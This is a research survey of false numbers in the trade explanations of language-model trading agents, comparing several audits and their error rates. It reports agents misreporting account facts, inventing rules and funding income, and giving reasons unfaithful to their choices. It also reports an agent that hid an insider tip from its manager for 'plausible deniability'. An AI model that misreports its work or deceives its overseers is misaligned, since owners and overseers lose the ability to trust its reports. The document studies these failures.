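# False numbers in the trade explanations of language-model trading agents

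## How a trading agent works, and what counts as a false number

A trading agent is a language model in a loop that reads market and account data and places orders through tools. These agents began to appear around 2022. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts 80 studies in which an agent issued trades and the researchers tracked the results. Conventional trading models typically forecast prices or returns without explaining them, but a trading agent usually also writes a rationale, a text that explains why it bought, sold or did nothing. Rationales tend to contain many prices, percentages, profits and indicators (numbers computed from past prices or volumes). Researchers have recorded cases in which some of those numbers were false.

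A numeric claim is one checkable statement of a number in a rationale, with its asset, quantity, time window and unit. A false number is a numeric claim that conflicts with the record, or that the agent presents as fact without a source in the record. Checking a claim against the record requires knowing which parts of a trade the model writes and which parts the platform stores.

### One decision from start to finish

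In October 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures with real money in its trading contest, Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* follows one trade by Anthropic's Claude from the prompt to the exit.

On the morning of 19 October, the harness (everything around the model: prompt template, tools, memory, order checks and logs) put a snapshot of the market and the account into Claude's prompt. Bitcoin was trading at 107,982.5 dollars. The account had 8,308.94 dollars in cash and one open position, in the cryptocurrency XRP. Claude worked through the data in a reasoning trace and returned an order to buy 0.62 bitcoin at 20-fold leverage, meaning a position worth twenty times the money put down. The position would close automatically if the price rose to 111,000 dollars or fell to 106,361. In the "justification"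 field of the same output, Claude cited a relative strength index of 62.5 and a price well above its 20-period average.

The platform's execution pipeline then passed the order to the exchange, Hyperliquid, and the account data in later prompts show a fill (an executed order, with its price, quantity and fee) at 108,026 dollars. Claude kept the position through 443 further evaluations. An automatic order closed it when the price crossed the upper exit, 15 hours and 44 minutes after the purchase.

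| Part of the decision | Who produces it | In the Bitcoin trade |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Platform | Price 107,982.5; cash 8,308.94 |
| Tool calls for data | Model asks, platform answers | None; all data came in the prompt |
| Order | Model | Buy 0.62 bitcoin at 20-fold leverage |
| Order checks | Platform | The order went through |
| Fill | Platform or exchange | 0.62 bitcoin at 108,026 |
| Ledger entry | Platform | New position, with its entry price |
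| Rationale | Model | "RSI at 62.5 shows room to run" |
| Memory | Both | Exit plan, copied into later prompts |

Other harnesses implement these steps differently. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models on ten Shanghai-listed stocks and allowed each up to 30 steps per decision, with tools for news, indicators, prices and the account. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which every cycle had to end in exactly one tool call to buy, sell or observe. Software checked balances, permitted tokens and price limits before it submitted anything. An order is therefore only a request, and a rationale that treats it as a completed trade may be wrong.

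It also matters when the agent writes its explanation. Claude wrote its justification with the order, before any fill. *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) audited agents that write a rationale with their orders, then a report after the platform has returned its receipts and the new account state. A wrong balance in the report is a mistake about data the agent had just received.

Memory blurs the division in the table because a prompt can contain numbers the model wrote earlier. Alpha Arena kept no long conversation history, but the account section of each later prompt repeated the exit plan, confidence score and dollar risk that Claude had written at the purchase, in the same line as the platform's entry price and profit. DX Terminal Pro agents also saw their own recent decisions, and Barton and colleagues warn that an agent that makes up an allocation rule can keep paying fees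 while its memory reinforces the rule. A number's presence in the prompt is therefore not quite enough to call it sourced without knowing whether the platform or the model produced it.

### Where agents trade, and who reads the reasons

In a simulated market, the simulation sets the prices. In the predecessor of DX Terminal Pro, for example, 36,651 agents traded tokens that agents had created, using a currency with no value outside the game. Paper trading uses simulated money at real market prices, as in the studies by Liu and colleagues and Tian and colleagues. Trading with live capital uses real money. In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded with ether, a cryptocurrency, deposited by their users.

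The setting determines which claims can be checked against the ledger, the platform's own record of cash, positions, fills and fees. Liu and colleagues' simulator fills every valid order at once, in full, at the snapshot price. Tian and colleagues' software fills purchases at the seller's quoted price and adds a small penalty and a fee. Both ledgers are authoritative for the paper account, but they don't show what a real exchange would have done. On Hyperliquid, the Bitcoin order filled 43.5 dollars above the snapshot price, so "bought at 107,982.5" would have been false there, though true in the Shanghai simulator. Live venues can also allow outside checks. Nof1 chose Hyperliquid partly because third parties can confirm there that each reported trade took place.

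Owners are the obvious readers of rationales. In DX Terminal Pro they could not pick individual trades, but they could rewrite the strategy, pause the agent or withdraw unused money, and they might naturally consult the agent's stated reasons first. The public reads rationales too; Nof1 posted its models' messages on a page called Model Chat. In systems that divide analysis, debate, trading and risk control among several agents, one agent's text becomes another's input. An agent also reads its own rationales when the harness carries old reasoning into new prompts. A person may doubt an odd figure and look it up, but an agent that finds the same figure in its prompt has little to distinguish it from market data unless the harness labels it.

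### The numbers that rationales cite most

**Return.** The return on an account is its final value divided by its starting value, minus one:

return = V_end / V_start − 1

Fees can turn a gain into a loss. Every swap in DX Terminal Pro cost 2.3%. Suppose an agent spends 1,000 dollars on a token, the price rises 3%, and the agent sells. The first fee leaves 977 dollars' worth of tokens, which rise in value to 1,006.31 dollars, and the second fee leaves 983.16 dollars. The trade's 3% gain before fees is a 1.7% loss after them.

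The base of the percentage matters as much. On 19 October the XRP position was up 4.3% by price. With 8-fold leverage, that gain was about a third of the money put up for the position. It was also 4.9% of the account's original 10,000 dollars. The statement "The trade has returned 4.3%" is correct only if the return is measured by price.

**Unrealised profit.** This is the gain on a position that the agent still holds. For a position that profits from rising prices:

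unrealised profit = quantity × (current price − entry price)

Shortly before the exit, the Bitcoin position had an unrealised profit of 0.62 × (110,857.5 − 108,026) = 1,755.53 dollars, the figure in the prompt. Profit is realised only on a sale, after fees are subtracted. Sale proceeds also include the money originally spent. Liu and colleagues' annotators had to distinguish unrealised profit, realised profit, sale proceeds and the day's price change before comparing a report with the ledger.

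The platform's figures for the XRP position are inconsistent. The quantity and prices in the first prompt imply an unrealised profit of 509.43 dollars, but the platform reported 493.42. The gap was again 16 dollars the next day. Rounding an entry price of about 2.3031 to 2.3 for display would produce exactly this gap. An agent that multiplied the displayed numbers correctly would have got a profit that didn't match its ledger.

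**Moving average.** A simple moving average is the mean of the last *n* prices. The exponential version (EMA) gives recent prices more weight. In both, *n* counts periods, which may be three minutes or a day long. Claude's prompt gave a 20-period EMA on three-minute data, which spans an hour, and another on four-hour data, which spans a little over three days. Bitcoin was above both but below the 50-period four-hour average of 110,571. In the same trace, Claude described ether as above its "20-day moving average". Nof1 published only the Bitcoin part of the market data, so we can't tell whether the prompt contained a 20-day average for ether, but both 20-period Bitcoin averages span far less than 20 days.

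**Relative strength index.** The RSI compares recent rises with recent falls on a scale from 0 to 100:

RSI = 100 − 100 / (1 + average gain / average loss)

The averages run over the last *n* periods, often 14. If the average gain is 3 dollars and the average loss is 2 dollars, the ratio is 1.5 and the RSI is 100 − 100/(1 + 1.5) = 60. Equal average gains and losses give an RSI of 50. Some charting programs use a plain mean and others use a running average that gives older changes gradually less weight, so two correct programs can return different RSI values for the same prices.

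Claude's prompt contained three current RSI readings for Bitcoin: 62.558 over seven three-minute periods, 61.28 over fourteen, and 45.44 over fourteen four-hour periods. The "62.5" in its justification matches the first, truncated to one decimal place. Claude also described the four-hour reading as a recovery "from oversold", which is doubtful. Traders commonly reserve that word for values under 30, the level at which Liu and colleagues' benchmark RSI strategy buys, and the lowest of the ten four-hour values in the prompt was 35.766.

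### Kinds of false number

In an invented example, an agent holds 200 shares of company A, bought at 48 dollars. Its snapshot lists A at 50 dollars with a 14-hour RSI of 41, and company B with an RSI of 68. Its rationale could be wrong in at least six ways.

- It gives a number with no source at all: "Funds bought $12 million of A this morning", when neither the snapshot nor any tool result has data on fund purchases.
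- It attaches a right value to the wrong asset or window: "A's RSI is 68", which is B's reading.
- It gets the arithmetic wrong: "A is up 6% since purchase", when a rise from 48 to 50 is 4.2%.
- It uses an out-of-date value: "A trades at $49.10", the price two decisions ago.
- It misstates an account fact: "After this morning's sale I hold 100 shares", when the platform rejected the sale and the ledger still lists 200.
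- It invents a rule or threshold: "My instructions are to sell when RSI drops below 45", when no instruction mentions RSI.

The last kind, an invented rule, is easy to overlook because it reads like policy rather than data. Before launch, Barton and colleagues found test agents justifying sales by citing a "Hierarchy rule #2" that nobody had written.

These kinds of false number overlap. A stale share count, for example, is both an outdated value and a misstated account fact. A value can also be for the right asset and the right day but have the wrong label. Liu and colleagues describe a report that presented a stock's turnover, the value of all trades in it, as confirmed net inflows of money. This kind of error is closest to the misattached values.

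A number without a source can count as false even when it is correct. For example, a model may correctly recall a company's revenue from its training data, though the harness never supplied it. If the agent presents that figure as fact, it counts as a false number, because a reader of the record cannot tell it from a made-up one. This strict rule is fair only if the platform has stored everything the agent was shown. If the agent read a news article and the platform kept only the headline, a figure from the article's body is unscorable, because the stored record can neither confirm nor refute it.

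Published measures use different definitions. *TradeArena*, the test system in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), flags claims about outside events that the log doesn't support, statements that contradict the direction of observed prices, confident calls based on weak evidence, and assurances of "no risk" after earlier failures. Some of these would involve a false number, but others would involve no number.

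### Failed forecasts, unfaithful reasons and lies

Claude's justification gave a target of 110,000 to 111,000 dollars, and the price reached it. If Bitcoin had fallen instead, the forecast would have failed without being a false number, because no record existed on 19 October of what the price would do next. A broken promise isn't a false number either. An agent that promises to keep 20% of its account in cash and ends with 15% has broken a commitment, and Tian and colleagues score commitments separately from factual reports. A forecast does become a false number when an agent reports it as something that has already happened. Liu and colleagues' annotators marked down a report that described a company's forecast profit as earnings already realised.

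A rationale can contain only true numbers and still mislead about why the agent traded. A rationale is called faithful if it names what actually drove the decision. Barton and colleagues describe an experiment called MEMEbench, which kept reconstructed market data unchanged while rotating the tokens' names, over 18,560 model calls and 383 names. Models picked tokens with animal names more often than others, while their explanations cited market data. Checking those citations against the snapshot would not have exposed the preference. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had a second language model label whether each explanation referred to the agent's position, past prices or news, but such labels don't show why the agent traded.

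Lying is a more serious charge because it requires an intention to mislead, which a mismatch alone does not establish. In one case from Tian and colleagues, an agent running on the model DeepSeek V3.2 reported its cash, account value and holdings correctly and wrote in its summary that it had sent no orders, but it entered two in the field for the number of filled orders. An agent trying to conceal the truth would be unlikely to state it in the next field, and Tian and colleagues decline to infer a motive or a mechanism.

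*When Agents Collude* (2026) describes a case in which the log does contain a stated aim. An agent running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B trades on an insider tip. It then writes in its private reasoning that the report to its manager must leave the tip out "to maintain plausible deniability", and plans to credit the trade to additional analysis instead. When the manager asks, it attributes the profit to luck. The agent stated its aim before the report, and its answer was consistent with that aim. This is still not proof, since private reasoning is also text from the model and may be as unfaithful as any rationale.

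## Documented cases and how often they occur

Researchers have published findings on four groups of trading agents, all of which ran between February and October 2026. Two groups ran on DX Terminal Pro and its successor, DXAP, platforms where users set up their own agents. The other two, AStockArena and FIDES-Live, were research audits with simulated accounts. Reported error rates range from zero to 86%, depending on the model and on what the researchers counted. Each study measured something that overlaps with false numbers, but none counted false numbers specifically, so the rates are hard to interpret without each study's definitions.

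### Fabrication with real money

DX Terminal Pro ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Its operator, the DX Research Group (DXRG), ran every agent on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Owners put 4,984 ether into 3,505 vaults, blockchain accounts from which an agent could trade but not withdraw money. Each agent made a decision roughly every five minutes. An agent that chose to observe (do nothing) still had to write a line or two naming the main market signal and the strategy or setting it was following. The agents made 7.5 million decisions, and roughly 300,000 led to a blockchain transaction.

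Six months later, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reported fabrication rates for the event. Over the three weeks, the rate fell from 13.3% to 6.1% among trades but stayed between 41% and 54% among observations.

Trades were rare, so the rate for observations applies to far more text. If these rates hold for the whole event, agents fabricated something in roughly 18,000 to 40,000 trades and in 3 to 4 million observations. Most of the fabrications in an agent's log would therefore have been in its reasons for not trading. The instructions may partly explain this. DXRG told agents to observe whenever they could not justify a trade with the exact text of the prompt or of the owner's strategy, so some poorly supported trades may have been recorded as observations with the same poor reasons.

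Barton and colleagues do not define fabrication or say whether a person or a model assigned the labels. They give the rates in one sentence of a passage about faulty memory, without a sample size or an uncertainty interval. They class the results in that part of the paper as firm unless marked otherwise, and by their own rules a firm result needs an uncertainty interval.

In the team's earlier paper on the same event, Barton and colleagues used "fabrication" for trading rules that nobody had written, and they had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label 4,900 sampled reasoning traces. The final prompt prohibited invented numeric thresholds, which are false numbers, but also invented motives such as "idle ETH urgency" and "buffer rebuild", which contain no number. If DXRG labelled the live trades by the same list, its rates include both kinds, and anywhere from very few to most of the trades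 counted as fabrications could contain a false number. The rates also don't continue the better-known fall from 57% to 3% in the team's pre-launch testing, because that figure covers only invented rules in decisions to sell.

DXRG changed nothing in the harness during the 21-day event, including the prompt template, model version, sampling settings and order checks, so better prompts cannot explain the fall over that period. However, owners could rewrite their strategies and change their settings, and the tournament periodically eliminated the weakest token. The agents' portfolios also grew more alike, and each prompt contained a different recent history. Any of these could have altered what an agent had to explain when it traded.

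The mix of agents may have changed too. If the agents that fabricated most often traded heavily in the first week and seldom in the third, the overall rate would fall even if no agent improved. A breakdown by vault would show whether this happened, but Barton and colleagues give only the overall rate. The rate among observations stayed steady, which is some evidence against a general improvement, since the same agents wrote those notes with the same model in the same weeks.

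### Funding income that nobody paid

DXRG's successor platform, DXAP, began on 8 June 2026. Its agents trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. By 15 August they had completed 231,638 decision rounds and 14,596 fills. Most accounts started with 10,000 dollars of paper money. On 22 July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran on Qwen3.7-plus, a newer Alibaba model.

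A contract that never expires has no final date on which its price must meet the price of the asset. Exchanges keep the two prices close with funding, a regular payment between traders on opposite sides of the contract. When the contract trades above the asset, traders who have bet on a rise pay those who have bet on a fall. When it trades below, the payment goes the other way. The amount depends on the size of the position:

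funding payment = position value × funding rate

On a 5,000-dollar position with a rate of 0.01% for the period, one side pays the other 50 cents. The payments recur while the position is open, so they can add up, and funding income is a normal item in the accounts of someone who trades these contracts on a real exchange.

DXAP's paper-trading software filled orders at the live market price and neither charged nor paid funding. Barton and colleagues nevertheless found that agents "fabricate funding income on a zero-funding venue". They don't say how many agents did so or how large the claimed sums were, so the case shows that the error happens but not how often.

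The claimed funding returns are still the clearest invented returns on record. The paper accounts received no funding in any period, so every positive figure was false. Most other reported returns leave some room for argument over fees or the base of the percentage. An agent may have had a reasonable basis for its figure, such as multiplying a real funding rate by the size of its position to get what a customer of the exchange would have earned, but the paper account never received that money. The exception is a small group of DXAP accounts that traded real money on Hyperliquid, where funding is not set to zero by design. A claim from one of those accounts would need to be checked against its own ledger.

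In another DXAP case, an agent ran 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy and was still citing its text three weeks later. If a deleted strategy contains a threshold, such as "sell after a 5% loss", an agent that cites it gives a number that was once correct but is now false. DXRG's research rules require its researchers to calculate profit from fills and disregard the profit figures that agents report.

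### Misquoted sources and wrong account figures

The stock-market audit AStockArena has much clearer definitions. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave 13 models a simulated account of 1 million yuan each. Every model made three decisions a day on 82 trading days from 2 March to 30 June 2026, or 246 decisions per model and 3,198 in all. GPT-5.1 never traded. Annotators reviewed 1,384 trades by the other twelve, spread over 1,070 decisions. Liu and colleagues call a decision with at least one reviewed trade a trading point.

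They applied eight checks, and only some of them can reveal a false number.

| Check | What it tests | Can a failure be a false number? |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Whether the agent filed a valid report | No |
| Rpt | Quantity described in the report against the change in the account | Yes, if there is a report |
| Call | Quantity ordered against the change in the account | No, an order is only a request |
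| Resp | Quantity in the platform's responses against the change in the account | No, the platform wrote it |
| R | Cited facts against their sources, and against the reasons and the trade | Sometimes |
| K | Whether the report dealt with the important facts available | No |
| D | Statements about the account against the ledger | Yes |
| Temp | Whether the explanation fits the agent's previous trade in that stock | Rarely |

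Software ran the Report, Rpt, Call and Resp checks on the logs. Two of the authors judged R, K, D and Temp, and two outside reviewers from a financial technology company helped settle their disagreements. A "gap" in any check means a confirmed failure or an unscorable case.

**Citations (R).** Liu and colleagues checked citations against their archive of the news and announcements available at each decision. Where they had saved only a headline, they judged only what the headline stated. They found R gaps in 399 of the 1,384 trades. Seven could not be scored, leaving 392 confirmed failures, or 28.3% of trades.

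Some of these failures resemble false numbers. The reports on forecast profit and turnover described earlier both failed R because each misstated what a real figure meant. Another worked case failed R because the agent sold a stock while citing favourable news about it, though nothing in the case suggests that a number was wrong. A report that mentioned a share buyback passed because it said, as its source did, that the buyback was only a proposal. Liu and colleagues don't divide the 392 failures by kind, so the number of misquoted figures among them is unknown.

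**Account facts (D).** This check comes closest to the definition of a false number. The annotators checked the agent's stated positions, purchase costs, profits and available cash against the ledger for the same stock at the same moment. They excluded 517 trades whose reports had no checkable statement about the account, such as those with only general remarks about risk. Of the remaining 867 trades, 147 (17.0%) had a confirmed error and another 17 could not be scored.

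The rates differ a great deal between models:

| Model | R gaps, % of trades | Confirmed account errors / trades with an account statement | Rpt gaps, % of trading points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7 | 71 / 178 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.5 | 9 / 115 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.0 | 5 / 135 | 11.6 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 29.9 | 15 / 32 | 11.3 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 29.8 | 9 / 50 | 2.9 |
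| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.4 | 0 / 12 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.2 | 4 / 16 | 25.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 24.2 | 7 / 26 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.4 | 6 / 47 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 Max | 21.3 | 11 / 54 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.7 | 10 / 80 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6 | 0 / 122 | 1.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap in account facts at 49.0% of its trading points, counting a trading point if any trade in it had a gap. Counted by trade, and only where the model made a statement about its account, the rate is 42.7%, or 39.9% without the unscorable cases. The gaps were also difficult to judge. Before the two annotators compared notes, one put the rate at 51.1% and the other at 39.9%.

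The model also gave the annotators the most to check, making account statements in 97% of its trades. GLM 4.7 Flash had a lower rate per trading point, 30.2%, but only because it seldom mentioned its account. When it did, it was wrong in 15 of 32 trades, a higher share than Claude Haiku 4.5's. An agent can therefore lower its rate per trading point by not mentioning its balance.

GPT-5.2 made no confirmed account errors in 122 trades with account statements, which is good evidence that it reports its account accurately. DeepSeek V3.1 also made none, but this is weaker evidence because it had only 12 such trades. A model with the average error rate of 17% would make no errors in 12 trades about one time in nine.

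Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for nearly half of the confirmed account errors. Without it, the overall error rate among trades with an account statement drops from 17.0% to 11.0%. The 17% figure therefore depends on which models were included, and a different set could easily give half or double that.

**Reported quantities (Rpt).** Qwen3 235B filed a valid report at every decision, but at 10 of its 40 trading points (25%), the quantity it reported did not match the change in the account.

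Its reports on other decisions were no better. Over all 246 decisions, 63 reports (25.6%) had mismatches, and 53 of these came from the 206 decisions without a reviewed trade. The correct quantity for those decisions was presumably zero, so the 53 reports would have described purchases or sales that never reached the account, which are false numbers under any definition. GLM 4.7's mismatch rate on the same check was 13.3%, but this equals its rate of missing or invalid reports, so it may not have misstated any quantities.

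### Why 72.99% is not a rate of false numbers

Liu and colleagues' main result is that 781 of the 1,070 trading points (72.99%) had a gap in at least one of the eight checks. This does not show that nearly three quarters of the agents' trades rested on false information.

Omissions make up a large part of the headline figure. For the K check, annotators listed the important facts in the archived material before seeing the agent's report, then checked whether the report dealt with them. An agent that cites a company's revenue growth but ignores a large loss in the same document fails K, even if every number it wrote is correct. K gaps affected 613 trades, 450 of which had no R gap. The headline figure also includes 30 trading points where the annotators confirmed no failure and the only problem was an unscorable case.

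The share with a gap falls to 28.52% when all 3,198 decisions are counted, including those without a trade. This isn't a rate of false numbers either, because the annotators did not review citations or account statements when an agent had not traded. At DX Terminal Pro, by comparison, fabrication was most common in reasons for not trading.

The published counts include 392 trades with a confirmed R failure and 147 with a confirmed account error. Some trades may have had both, so these counts give a narrower estimate of 392 to 539 trades, or 28% to 39% of those reviewed. This range still includes distorted facts that involve no number. It leaves out misreported quantities, and none of the eight checks was designed to catch a wrong indicator, such as an RSI that nobody computed.

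Newer models did better on account facts. Liu and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Sol through the same 246 decisions. It made 96 trades with no account errors or mismatched quantities, though 41 of the trades had a gap in R or K. They also gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ten past decisions each. Neither model misquoted a source or misstated its account, but GPT-6 Astra left out important facts in two decisions and GPT-5.6 Sol in five. Ten decisions is a small sample, and each model in the main study ran only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Still, the results suggest that strong models are getting balances wrong less often but continue to leave out important facts.

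### Failed reports and wrong values

In FIDES-Live, Tian and colleagues at the company DGrid AI tested the simpler question of whether an agent can copy its own account data correctly. They ran ten models on six cryptocurrencies from 30 September to 7 October 2026, with 10,000 dollars of paper money per account and a decision about every 15 minutes. The audit covers 7,299 account-rounds, each consisting of one account's decision and everything that followed from it.

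After each round, each agent had to report its cash, account value, holdings and the number of orders filled in that round. Software counted a report as accurate only if it had the required format and all four entries were correct. Of 7,265 scorable reports, 6,597 (90.81%) were accurate. A smaller trial with American stocks and funds gave a similar result, with 274 accurate reports out of 309.

The software could not read 397 (59%) of the 668 failed cryptocurrency reports. Of these, 395 were not valid JSON, the structured text format it required, while one was cut off and one was empty. The other 271 failed reports were readable but had wrong or missing entries. They made up only 3.9% of all readable reports, and Tian and colleagues warn against treating even these as proven fabrications, because a missing entry also counts as a failure.

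DeepSeek V3.2 had the worst result, with 90 accurate reports out of 628 (14.33%). The other 538 failed, but not all of them contained false numbers. Across all ten models, 271 failures were readable reports with bad entries. Tian and colleagues don't break that figure down by model, but DeepSeek must account for at least 141 of the 271, because the other nine models had only 130 failures of any kind, 127 of them from Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek could account for all 271.

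| DeepSeek V3.2's 538 failed reports | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable output | 267 (50%) | 397 (74%) |
| Readable, with wrong or missing entries | 141 (26%) | 271 (50%) |

At least about half of DeepSeek's failures were unusable output. At most 43% of its scorable reports were readable but contained a wrong value, and the true share may be much lower.

The individual errors also vary. In the case described earlier, DeepSeek may have reported two filled orders because it counted fills from previous rounds. That would be a real number for the wrong period, which the software would also have rejected. In another round without orders, it reported 1,584,655,368 fills. The account had nine fills in the whole audit, so a running total could not explain that number.

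Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3.2 and found account errors in only 10 of 80 trades with an account statement. The difference may have much to do with format. In their main run, the model failed to file a valid report in about 1% of decisions, but when they later repeated ten past decisions, it failed in six. DGrid AI also reached its models through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to model providers. The gateway returned more than one identifier for DeepSeek, so the same version of the model may not have answered every time.

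The overall accuracy in FIDES-Live also depends on which models were reporting. It rose from 84.80% on 30 September to 97.33% on 7 October, although the reporting instructions stayed the same. Part of the rise came from DeepSeek supplying only 16 account-rounds in the session that began on 7 October, while each of the other models supplied 75. A similar shift could also explain the falling rate at DX Terminal Pro.

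Tian and colleagues checked the four entries and the format with software but did not check the rationales, so an agent could have justified a purchase with an invented RSI and still received a perfect score. Only 3.11% of valid decisions included an order, so most of the reports described uneventful rounds. The 90.81% is best read as a measure of how reliably agents copy a few numbers they are given.

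### Who ran the studies, and what outsiders can check

DXRG measured fabrication on platforms it operates. It has published unflattering results, including that DXAP's agents lose money, and has retracted three of its earlier findings. Anyone can inspect DX Terminal Pro's trades and its owners' settings on the public blockchain, but nobody can reproduce the rates without a definition of fabrication. For DXAP, the lab releases only summary data because the raw logs identify users.

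Liu and colleagues have promised to release their code, annotations and prompts, which would let others separate the misquoted figures from the other R failures. DGrid AI supplies its analysis code and processed results with the paper, so others can recompute the totals. But checking an individual report against the original account data requires files that the company has not committed to releasing.

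| Study and platform | What it counted | Rate | Who ran it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barton and colleagues, DX Terminal Pro | "Fabrication", undefined | 13.3% falling to 6.1% of trades; 41–54% of observations | DXRG, the operator | Trades yes, fabrication rates no |
| Barton and colleagues, DXAP | Invented funding income | None given | DXRG, the operator | Summary data only |
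| Liu and colleagues, AStockArena | Confirmed failures in citing sources (R) | 28.3% of 1,384 trades | University researchers | After the promised release |
| Same | Confirmed errors about the account (D) | 17.0% of 867 trades with an account statement | Same | Same |
| Same | Reported quantity differs from the account, or no valid report (Rpt) | 0% to 25.0% of trading points, by model | Same | Same |
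| Same | Any gap in eight checks, including omissions and unscorable cases | 72.99% of 1,070 trading points | Same | Same |
| Tian and colleagues, FIDES-Live | Reports with a bad format or a wrong or missing entry | 9.19% of 7,265 scorable reports | DGrid AI | Totals yes, single reports no |
| Same | Readable reports with a wrong or missing entry | 3.9% of 6,868 readable reports | Same | Same |

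## Why agents state numbers that are not true

An agent that writes "RSI at 73" when the current reading is 62.6 may have guessed, read the wrong end of a list, miscalculated or repeated a number from an old note. These errors produce the same sentence in the rationale but usually leave different traces in the log, so a reader who knows those traces can often tell which error occurred.

Researchers tested some of the seven causes below by changing a prompt or an input and measuring the effect. They inferred others from theory or from single cases, so the evidence for those is weaker.

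| Cause | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|
| A value is missing and the model supplies one | Theory and recorded cases; inferred for trading agents |
| The model misreads data it was given | A prompt change that removed the error, without published rates |
| The model does arithmetic in prose | Recorded cases that anyone can recalculate |
| Memory keeps old text alive | Recorded cases, and prompt tests that changed several things at once |
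| A soft number hardens into a rule | Prompt tests with measured trading rates |
| A handover drops the qualifiers | Controlled experiment on decisions; the step to false numbers is inferred |
| The reasons follow the choice | Experiment on hidden influences; the step to false numbers is inferred |

### A missing value and a required reason

Every order in Alpha Arena came with a justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1, a profit target and a stop-loss price. DX Terminal Pro required a reason even when the agent did nothing. If the snapshot lacks the value that would support the reason, the model can report that it is missing or write something plausible, and its training favours the plausible answer.

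Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this habit to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles a very large body of examples. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones:

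error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / plausible errors) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's own probabilities would missort an even mix of true statements and random errors. The last two terms are often small. The ratio is tiny for birthdays, because a person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is low after pretraining. A model that missorts 10% of such statements will therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it generates them. Yesterday's closing price for a share is like a birthday in that no pattern in language predicts it.

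Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They typically give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing beats admitting ignorance even at 1%. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would average 2*p* − 1 points and would beat an admission only above 50%. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

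Kalai and colleagues did not study trading agents, which can copy most of the figures they need from the prompt. Their explanation fits best when the snapshot is missing a figure the agent needs.

Such cases also occur in financial work. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) of Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. One answer used a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the available data. Another gave a price-to-earnings ratio (the share price divided by earnings per share) of 22, though the source only described the company as "overvalued". Other answers replaced missing earnings with zero or gave every bank the same score of 0.85.

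These were chat services with web access, and they placed no orders. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw fewer errors in later model versions, but the same types of error persisted into January 2026. They publish no error rates because, they argue, the rates depend too heavily on the prompt and the model.

A value can also go missing without anyone noticing. In one of DXRG's tests, Barton and colleagues found that 14.9% of tool calls had failed even though the connection reported success, because the error message was inside an apparently normal reply. They don't say whether the agents filled those gaps with invented values. *FinHopper* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step financial questions, describes how an agent can fabricate an intermediate answer that invalidates the later steps.

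Searching the prompt, the tool results and the agent's earlier text for a number helps show whether the agent invented it. If the number appears in none of them and no calculation from the snapshot produces it, invention is the most likely explanation. The search has to cover the contents of each tool reply, because a status of "success" is weak evidence that the reply contained the number. An identical figure for several unrelated assets, like the 0.85 for the banks, is another possible sign of invention.

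### Data that the model misreads

Nof1's early prompts for Alpha Arena listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read the lists in the opposite direction, even though the prompt explicitly stated the order, and drew the wrong conclusions about the market. Nof1 then reversed the lists, and the error stopped.

In the Bitcoin prompt from 19 October, for example, the ten seven-period RSI values started at 73.026 and ended at 62.558. A model that read the data backwards would take every number from the snapshot but report a current RSI of 73, above the level of 70 at which traders commonly call an asset overbought. It would also describe the 256-dollar rise across the ten prices as a fall.

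Nof1 saw the problem in development runs before the contest, and it doesn't name the models or say how often they made the mistake. Still, reordering the data worked after written notes had failed, which is fairly direct evidence that the order caused the error.

Labels cause similar trouble. Nof1 at first used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, and the models sometimes guessed the meaning correctly and sometimes couldn't decide what to do. Clear definitions solved this. The published prompt still has a misleading label. It heads the price series "by minute", although a note further up gives the interval as three minutes. An agent that took the heading literally would report that the 256-dollar rise took nine minutes, when the ten prices actually span 27.

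Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found similar mix-ups in data that the chat services had retrieved themselves. In one, a model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, in place of those of Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish travel-technology company. In another, a model took a price-to-earnings ratio of 18.34 from the wrong row of a web table. Models also combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, and debt in dollars with a market value in euros.

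A misread number usually exists somewhere in the stored data, under another company, date, row or unit. An exact match to several decimal places is unlikely to be a lucky guess. If the data is a list, the opposite end is a good place to check first. A corrupted data feed can also put a false number into a rationale without the model inventing or misreading anything. In that case, the number will match the stored data exactly.

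### Arithmetic done in prose

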